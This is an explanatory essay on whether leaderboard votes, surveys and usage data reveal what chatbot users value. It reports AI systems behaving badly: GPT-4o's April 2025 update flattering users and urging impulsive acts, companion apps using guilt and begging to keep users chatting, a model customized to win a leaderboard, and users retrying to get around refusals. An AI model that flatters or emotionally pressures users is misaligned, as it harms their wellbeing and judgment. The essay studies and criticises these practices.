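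The rule underestimated how often the favored model won when both models came from the same company. Relative to votes between unrelated models, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of one model, 1.26 times for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. When ties count as half a win, the effect is smaller, and the multiplier for two versions of one model falls to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction.

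One explanation is that near-copies share most of their traits, so a vote between them depends on the few details that differ. The effect could also arise because voters disagree about a company's house style. If some like it and others dislike it, votes between the company's models and a rival's will be noisy, but the style won't affect votes between two of the company's own models. Bakshi and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations using Arena's data.

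To test Luce's rule itself, they had four AI judges choose among two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of A raised the odds of judges choosing the outside option over A by about 10%, as the bus example predicts. When they compared choices within the same prompt, the average shift was only about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the larger figure may therefore come from related models doing well or badly on the same prompts. AI judges are also a doubtful substitute for people on this point.

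The effect on the leaderboard is small, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. Correcting for it moved the average model by 2.2 points and no model by more than 8. The effect matters more to someone who wants to isolate a value. If a developer releases a new version of a model that differs mainly in refusing less, the two versions' overall ratings will probably understate how strongly voters prefer one to the other. Pairing the versions directly avoids this. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 points.

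### A model built for the voters

Developers can also shape a model to suit the people who vote. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard, where it came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it as experimental, but according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many people assumed it was the public version. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

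LMArena, as Arena was then called, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents'. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that the unmodified model ranked below months-old rivals when it joined the site.

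Real people picked the chattier answers in these votes, and the main complaint was that they couldn't get the same model elsewhere. But the two versions belonged to the same model family, so much of the gap between them probably came from how they talked. A developer that can shift a model's result this much by changing how it talks could presumably do the same by making it flatter users or refuse less often.

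### Private tests and unequal data

Meta had tried many other versions before the launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled battles between January and March 2025 and found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main site under anonymous names. Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. A developer could see each variant's score and release the highest-scoring one without ever disclosing the rest. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome as well as unusual access to evidence.

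Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the top scorer is usually one that got lucky. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

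Arena correctly replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, and a gap of 17 points is unremarkable when each margin is about 20 points. But this hardly refutes the argument, since a developer can exploit luck of that size. The dispute over the total gain is harder to follow. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that even this disappears as new votes come in.

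Arena's figure is plausible as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would be rated roughly 14 points too high. But real variants differ in quality. If the true ratings of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best would be about 40 points above the average and would keep that lead in new votes. Arena considers such testing a service because it helps developers find their best model. This defence holds only to the extent that voters reward what they would value on reflection.

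Developers also learn from the conversations. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, and it read the paper as claiming only 8.8%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to almost 39%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large companies submit more models because they build more.

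Singh and colleagues tested whether such data helps by training a model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain in human votes. Still, training on the questions voters ask would be expected to improve a model's results with them.

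### The rules now, and who pays

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the released one, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Scores from pre-release votes are preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which removes most of the effect of luck. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles, after Singh and colleagues complained that it had dropped 205 without notice.

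Arena did not adopt their two strongest proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and to cap the number in testing at, say, three per developer. Developers can still test several variants, withdraw them, and receive the results and conversation data privately. Only 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rules as of April 2026, also let a developer choose a system prompt (standing instructions that steer a model's behaviour) for a public model on the site, which could have allowed the model to behave differently there than it did for its ordinary users. The current rules no longer include this provision.

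Arena now makes money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025, LMArena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, including samples of the feedback behind the results. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 annualized revenue from these sales was $100 million, more than triple the December rate. When the project became a company, its founders promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, which allows some outside checks, and nothing in the dispute with Singh and colleagues shows that paying customers get better ratings.

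Even if the ranking were fair, the service would still help developers learn what wins votes. If they all act on the same information, their models may come to share the habits that voters reward, and votes would then no longer measure preferences about those habits.

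## Do people reward the answers they say they want?

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with votes by asking people directly. Surveys can cover behavior that doesn't differ between the answers people vote on, and chatbots in general rather than one reply. But people don't always act on what they say, as studies of privacy have often found. To check whether they do with chatbots, researchers need to know both what people say they want and how those same people react to chatbots' replies.

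### Asking and watching the same people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study from late 2023 that recorded both what people said they wanted from an AI and which answers they preferred. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that an AI model had attributes such as factuality and safety. They also wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Most then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on a controversial topic.

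Up to four models answered each opening prompt. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the site recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated that model's first answer on the attributes from the survey, said how much each attribute had influenced their choice, and commented in their own words.

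Kirk and colleagues noticed that the reasons people gave for their choices correlated only weakly with their survey responses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this gap using 29,347 opening answers from 21 models, rated by the 1,396 participants who had at least one conversation. They used a program to measure twelve features of each answer, including seven rough stand-ins for attributes in the survey and five features that were not in the survey.

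Their regression compares answers to the same prompt, rated by the same person:

rating = starting level for the conversation + sum of (weight × feature) + adjustment for the model + adjustment for screen position + noise

The starting level accounts for whatever a conversation's answers share, such as a generous rater or a difficult question, so the weights show which features distinguish the better-rated answers from the others. As in style control, features are measured in standard deviations.

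| Attribute in the survey | Average importance | What the program measured | Rating points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 90 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Factual and informative | 89 | Numbers and capitalised words | −0.51 |
| Well written and coherent | 87 | Absence of cut-offs and repetition | +1.58 |
| Safe | 81 | Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 |
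| Summarises multiple viewpoints | 76 | Phrases such as "critics" or "both sides" | +0.65 |
| Creative and inspiring | 70 | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Reflects my values or culture | 54 | Similarity to the participant's self-description | +0.83 |
| Not in the survey | | Length | +5.56 |
| Not in the survey | | Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Not in the survey | | Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
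| Not in the survey | | Phrases that praise or validate the user | +0.09 |
| Not in the survey | | Refusal or "as an AI" language | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, even though the survey didn't ask about it. Its effect of 5.56 points was still modest, because the best and worst answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart. The twelve features and the adjustments for model and position together explained only about a quarter of the variation within conversations. As with arena ratings, the model adjustment probably includes part of people's reaction to the model's values.

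These weights are based on answers from 2023 models under unusual conditions. The models had instructions to keep answers within 50 words, and 13% of the answers hit a limit and ended mid-sentence, so longer answers may have won simply because they were more complete. The refusal measure also counts phrases such as "as a language model", which chatbots of that period often put before good answers, so the −2.14 reflects people's reactions to those phrases as well as to refusals.

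A person can care a great deal about how a chatbot behaves without wanting it to share their outlook, so the low score for "reflects my values" doesn't necessarily show that people care little about a model's values. The score measures only how important participants think it is for answers to match their own values. They rated safety and covering multiple viewpoints as much more important, and both also involve behavior people can disagree about. Participants also differed widely on whether a model should reflect their values, with a standard deviation of 26 points around the average of 54.

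### A gap that depends on the measure

If people reward what they say they want, those who put safety first should favour cautious answers more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction for all seven attributes. Many participants had rated nearly everything as important, so the researchers used relative priorities, meaning how far each person rated an attribute above or below their own average.

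People's stated priorities made almost no difference. When an attribute was one standard deviation higher among a person's priorities, the weight on its text measure rose by 0.09 points on average (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25), so the true average could well be zero.

The researchers then measured the attributes in a second way, by averaging participants' opinions of how safe, factual or creative each model's answers were. To keep the test fair, they averaged the opinions of one half of the participants and ran the test on the other half. People who gave an attribute higher priority did give higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. The average coefficient was 0.93 when the researchers tested this measure on its own, and 0.85 when the regression also included the text measures.

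The same stated preferences therefore look empty or informative depending on what the researcher compares them with. The text measures were often poor substitutes for what people noticed. For example, the number of cautious phrases in an answer was almost unrelated to how safe participants found it. Suppose someone asks whether they can mix two cleaning products, and one answer says "no, the fumes can kill you" while another says it is important to consider safety and consult a professional. A program that counts cautious phrases would score the second higher, but a person who cares about safety might reasonably prefer the first.

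The average of 0.85 also hides differences between attributes. The coefficient was 0.88 for safety and 0.94 for multiple viewpoints, both clearly above zero, which is some evidence that people who say they want these kinds of conduct also reward them. For "reflects my values", it was only 0.17, with a standard error of 0.29. This isn't surprising, because average opinion can indicate whether a model is safe, but a model that other people find close to their values may be far from a particular user's.

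### Asking for shorter answers

People's written comments were a better guide to how much they cared about length. Chen and colleagues searched the comments and found that 7% of participants asked at least once for a shorter answer and 24% asked at least once for a longer one. The search missed roughly four fifths of such requests, mostly indirect ones, so the true shares are probably higher.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. By the regression's estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a length weight about 6 points lower than someone who never did, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. The link also held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so it doesn't arise just from people describing ratings they had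 already given. The relative priorities participants stated in the survey had no detectable link with the weight they gave length.

This contrast is a reason to ask specific questions. Someone who says that answers should be informative might want longer or shorter ones, while someone who calls an answer "too long" almost certainly wants a shorter one. The same probably applies to values. Most people would probably agree that a chatbot should be honest, but they might disagree about whether it should tell you that your novel is dull when you only asked about the spelling.

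Even specific comments hardly helped to predict which answer a person would prefer. The researchers tried to predict which of two answers a participant had rated higher in conversations they had held back. A regression that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. Adding a participant's comments from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. No other personal information did better, and demographics made the predictions worse. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

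People don't all want the same thing. The researchers estimate that the weight on length has a standard deviation of 4.39 points between people, and the weight on refusal and disclaimer language has a standard deviation of 3.43. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in ten prefers shorter answers and roughly a quarter prefer answers that contain refusal or disclaimer language, other things equal. But six conversations per person are too few to identify who these people are. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02, but simulations with real, stable differences of this size produced similarly low correlations.

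### Four explanations for the gap

The most familiar explanation for a mismatch between words and behaviour is that people may not know what influences them. Participants' stated reasons partly fit this explanation. When they explained a choice, the importance they gave an attribute depended mostly on how well they thought the answer did on it, and hardly at all on measurable features such as length. But they also tended to see longer answers as more factual. A participant who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be honestly describing an impression without realising that length helped to create it.

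But a better measure of safety or helpfulness did reveal a link between priorities and ratings, so poor self-insight can't be the whole problem. The bigger problem may be that people struggle to put their priorities into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries with real money at stake, then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The AI predicted 74% of a person's new choices from 13 past ones, and 71% from the written instructions. It could match that 71% with just two past choices. Instructions written by an AI in the participants' position worked about as well as the past choices, so the preferences could be put into words, but people had difficulty doing it. The gap is small, though, and attitudes to risk are much simpler than views on how a chatbot should treat its users.

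Mismeasurement explains more of the PRISM results, and it may also explain a similar finding about fiction. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers 34 questions about their reading habits and tastes, then had each reader choose one extract from each of 100 pairs of short literary extracts. A model trained on some of a reader's choices predicted others correctly 75.8% of the time, compared with about 62% for the best model that used the survey answers. But the survey questions covered qualities such as gripping plots and rich characters, which a 150-word extract can hardly show.

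The 75.8% is also probably too high, because the researchers tested each reader's model on ten pairs at a time after using those same pairs to choose the best of ten training stages. A simpler regression without this selection predicted about 62% of choices correctly when trained on a reader's own choices. The best model using survey answers did equally well, but it had also learned from other readers' choices, so it is unclear how much the survey contributed. LiteraryTaste is therefore weak evidence that people's choices contradict what they say about their taste.

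General quality might explain the more hopeful PRISM result. Models that people considered safe also tended to seem helpful, factual and well written, with an average correlation of 0.92 between the attributes, so the link between priorities and ratings might only reflect a liking for good models. Chen and colleagues tested this by pairing each priority with the wrong attribute, for example comparing how much people cared about safety with how creative the models seemed. The average coefficient fell from 0.93 to −0.06. When they removed the quality that all the attributes shared, a smaller but clear link of 0.29 remained. General quality therefore can't be the main reason for the link.

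Averaging is harder to rule out as an explanation. The opinions about a model come from many people, which smooths out their errors, whereas a text measure depends on one short answer. The researchers also combined all twelve text features to best match people's impressions of each attribute. These combinations gave an average coefficient of 0.33, between those of the other two measures, but they predicted individual impressions poorly. Some of the averaged opinions' advantage may therefore come from being less noisy rather than from being closer to what people meant.

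What people reward also depends on context, which a single slider for an attribute "in general" can't capture. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and the penalty for refusal and disclaimer language was 1.18 points smaller. People may accept "I don't have personal opinions" more readily in response to a question about abortion than one about dinner.

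Ratings can also change when the content stays the same. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. One participant said "Hello" to the model three times, got the same greeting back each time and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that some ratings express no preference, because people give an answer whenever a form requires one.

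Their headline figure makes the problem look worse than it probably is. The typical person's ratings differed by at least 15 points on 56% of their own repeated pairs, but the share across all 683 pairs was only 20%, which could happen if a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs. PRISM also showed several answers together, so a plain greeting may have received 100 beside a broken reply and 10 beside a friendlier one. And random ratings would not produce the patterns Chen and colleagues found, in which people's priorities fit only the right attributes.

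Mismeasurement is the best-supported explanation for the gap in PRISM, though context and unstable ratings also contribute. People probably also have limited self-insight, mainly about which features of an answer create an impression, but they seem to know reasonably well which impressions they want.

### What changed in two years

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants in September 2025 and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. The share who used chatbots every day had risen from 5% to 32% by then. Even so, 92% agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences, which suggests that they hadn't written it carelessly. People may be inclined to endorse their own words, but these participants could also edit the text, and fewer than half did.

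The participants then talked to four versions of a small Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary version. The researchers had trained another on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third on the same ratings with an adjustment for each person. The fourth received a description of the user, which for some participants included their stated preferences. After one answer from each, participants chose their favourite:

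| Version | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained with an adjustment for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary version | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's ratings, which fits the small gains from personal information in the reanalysis. The description of the user seems to have made answers less popular, but the version that used it also wrote the shortest answers. Once the researchers adjusted for length, that version was no longer detectably less popular than the ordinary one, so its poor result is not good evidence against listening to what people say they want.

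Training on the ratings also raised the models' scores from an AI judge by 0.50 points for sycophancy and 0.63 points for relationship-seeking, on a ten-point scale. Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend and encouraging an emotional connection. People gave higher ratings to answers that showed more of either trait. At equal length, and with the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on the 100-point scale, compared with 4.88 points for specificity. Taking clear positions made no detectable difference, although Movva and colleagues had found that people were less likely to favour answers with definitive opinions in the original PRISM data.

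In the reanalysis of the 2023 ratings, phrases such as "great question" gave responses almost no advantage. The models and conversations had changed by 2025, but the results may also differ because sycophancy was measured differently. The AI judge counted unwarranted agreement and avoiding disagreement as sycophancy, and a model can do both without stock praise.

### Which should count?

The argument for using behaviour as evidence is that people react to things they would never think to mention. Participants' choices showed how much length mattered to them without their having to predict it, and people in the lottery experiment gave an AI slightly more useful information by choosing than by writing.

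But different measures of behaviour also disagree, so anyone who wants to follow people's behaviour still has to decide which behaviour to follow. In PRISM-X, a person's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. The model that people wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

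The case for trusting stated preferences is that they can express what a quick reaction leaves out, such as a view about how chatbots should treat everyone, including users who might act on bad advice. In PRISM, factuality and professionalism were among the main principles in people's descriptions of a good AI, and flattery is hard to reconcile with either. But participants also wanted "humanness", which might partly explain why people reward friendliness. Kirk and colleagues warn that training on immediate reactions can strengthen traits that serve people badly over months or years, though their experiment did not follow participants long enough to observe such harm.

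How much weight to give people's reactions and their stated preferences should depend on when a trait's effects appear. A tedious answer mostly bothers readers while they are reading it, so their reactions are good evidence about length and layout. Flattery and unsafe advice usually do harm later, so considered, specific statements of what people want should count for more on those traits, and also on rules that affect other people.

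When users' ratings conflict with their instructions, the users could help decide which to follow. A chatbot might tell a user that they asked for frank criticism but rated the gentler answer higher in eight cases out of ten. Some users would change their instructions, and others would still ask for frank answers. They would probably need to see the evidence before deciding. When Ellis and Huang let participants choose whether the AI should rely on their past choices or their instructions, the participants picked the more accurate source about half the time.

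## Do return visits and longer conversations show what users value?

Unlike most votes, a decision to keep using a chatbot can reflect how its advice turned out. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and doesn't judge success by time spent. But people also return to products they don't value, and they may stop using one because it has already done what they needed.

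### What each measure counts

Companies can record several kinds of continued use, and each has explanations other than approval.

| Measure | What it records | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Next message | The user writes again after an answer | A wrong or incomplete answer, a retry, a task with several steps |
| Session length | How long a visit lasts | Long-winded answers, difficulty stopping |
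| Daily return | The user comes back the next day | Habit, a daily work task, dependence |
| Subscription renewal | The user keeps paying | Automatic payment, saved conversations, no good alternative |
| Thumbs-up | The user marks an answer as good | Enjoyment of flattery, failure to notice an error |

Low numbers are ambiguous too. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg and leaves after getting the right answer has got what they wanted in a very short session. A user may also end the conversation if a chatbot says their business plan will fail, but keep talking if it praises the plan.

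### What users do after a refusal

Arena voters penalise refusals, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether refusals also make users less likely to send another message. Simply comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading, because models mostly refuse risky prompts and people who send those tend to leave sooner whatever the answer. Users of the open model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal, but adjustment reduced the difference to 3 points.

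The method uses the randomness in how chatbots choose their words. By chance, the same model can refuse a prompt one day and answer it the next. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo open with the same request for a cartoon plot in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once.

Kireyev took conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept those whose first prompt had at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. An AI judge labelled each first answer as a refusal or not. A statistical model then used the prompt's meaning and risk score to predict two things: how likely the chatbot was to refuse, and how likely the user was to write again if it answered. For each refused conversation, the basic comparison is

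effect = (1 if the user wrote again, 0 if not) − predicted chance of writing again after an answer

In one of the nine refused cartoon conversations, the predicted chance was 0.29 and the user left, so the effect is −0.29. The average over all refused conversations gives a first estimate. Kireyev corrects it using the conversations in which the chatbot answered, since these show whether the predictions were too high or too low. Prompts that the chatbot was likely to refuse count most in this correction.

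The study covers 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset, and 13 of those combinations gave estimates precise enough to use. Two samples come from WildChat, one of general traffic and one of only prompts with a risk score.

| Model | Conversations | Change in chance of writing again (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
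| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
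| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Refusals clearly reduced the chance of another message in seven cases, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six show no clear effect, but some of these estimates are more precise than others. The interval for GPT-4.1-mini rules out all but a tiny effect, while the interval for GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts is wide enough to include a large one. GPT-4o appears twice with quite different results, so the effect of a refusal depends on who is asking as well as on the model.

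The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to show that refusals made people more likely to continue, but many of the messages they sent were attempts to get around the refusal. Kireyev found that 41% of the messages were empty, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the messages that contained text, 78% repeated the refused request or tried harder to get around the refusal. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate shrank to +1.9 points, so a group of persistent users probably accounts for most of the original estimate. A company that used these messages as a measure of engagement would mistake attempts to get past the model's rules for approval.

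It is just as hard to tell why people leave a conversation. One WildChat user asked GPT-4 Turbo the same yes-or-no question in two conversations in the same month. The user dropped the conversation in which the model refused and continued the other. RAW counts the first as a lost user, but that person may have opened a new chat to try again. In WildChat's GPT-4 Turbo data, 93% of conversations came from internet addresses that appear more than once. An answer also gives people more to respond to than a refusal does, so a drop in messages after a refusal doesn't show that they object to the model's rules.

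The causal claim is justified only if, among prompts with the same meaning and risk score, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's next step. This assumption could fail if, for example, the model reacts to a jailbreak phrase that the measure of meaning misses. In six of the 13 cases, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, but the other seven results are less secure. The result for Vicuna-13b also depended on which AI judge identified the refusals. With a different judge, the drop was no longer distinguishable from zero.

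A more basic limitation is that the method works only when models are inconsistent. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, so predictably that Kireyev could not precisely estimate how users reacted to the refusals. A model's values are what it does consistently, and the more predictable its refusals are, the less RAW can reveal about how users react to them. Most of the models also date from 2023 or 2024, and the newest, GPT-4.1-mini, is from April 2025. Their users were often enthusiasts trying out free research sites, so the numbers may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

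### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well on several of these measures but made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

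Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Such tests cover thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers and usage patterns, and the results were favourable. The company's other tests generally looked good too, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test results and released the update because users seemed to like it.

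The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities. According to its second account, problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even when A/B tests look good, and testers' impressions count for more. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, run early trials with volunteers and announce small changes more clearly.

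Neither account mentions return rates. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

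The A/B test was probably good evidence that the update made people return more often, but it could not show why. The agreement between ratings, paired choices and return visits doesn't help much either, because enjoying praise could raise all three. Greater capability is a less likely explanation, since early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on users' head-to-head choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*.

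The backlash doesn't prove that most users disliked the update, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the complaints as coming from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, so nobody knows whether the people who liked it in the test would have tired of it.

Safety and return visits continued to conflict after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more on delusional thinking, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Earlier research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes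 on average. This is a correlation, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that heavier use means greater benefit.

### Staying on after saying goodbye

An experiment can test whether people stay because they are enjoying themselves. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, began with apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt, to keep the user there. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

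The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies to the goodbye and could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
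|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one, but enjoyment didn't explain any of the increases. People who were told that the companion had one more thing to say were curious. Others replied out of anger or politeness. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

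The arm-grabbing reply roughly quadrupled the time people stayed, but it made readers much more inclined to quit the app. A company that judged the reply by session length would keep it, though it might drop it after seeing cancellations. It would not catch the most effective tactic that way. The promise of one more thing kept people longest and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit, although readers found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Readers stated these intentions after reading a single exchange, and people might react differently to the tenth such promise.

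### Liking less, wanting more

Return visits raise a similar question over weeks instead of minutes. Psychologists distinguish the pleasure an experience gives (liking) from the urge to have it again (wanting). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while liking it less.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in a randomised trial of 2,028 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting a Llama model's internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship.

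In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that relied on first impressions would have greatly overestimated how much people would prefer the warm versions after a month.

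Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and the gap grew over the month. People who had used those versions were also more interested in AI companionship afterwards. But the trial found no benefit to their emotional health or their social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people. Engagement and attachment were both highest when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking, and the typical chatbot released in 2025 was not far below that level.

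Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their wanting rose while their liking fell. That figure is uncertain because both trends are noisy, so some people would show this pattern by chance, and because much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. The trial measured how attached people felt and what they intended, but not whether they would have kept coming back on their own, because the researchers scheduled the sessions.

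### How more use can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model mathematically how much people use a platform can differ from how much they value it. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

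Their model is about social media, but it carries over to chatbots if each post becomes one exchange of messages. It divides the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and counts only what the deliberate self wants as the user's real preference. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an exchange while the user still has something to gain.
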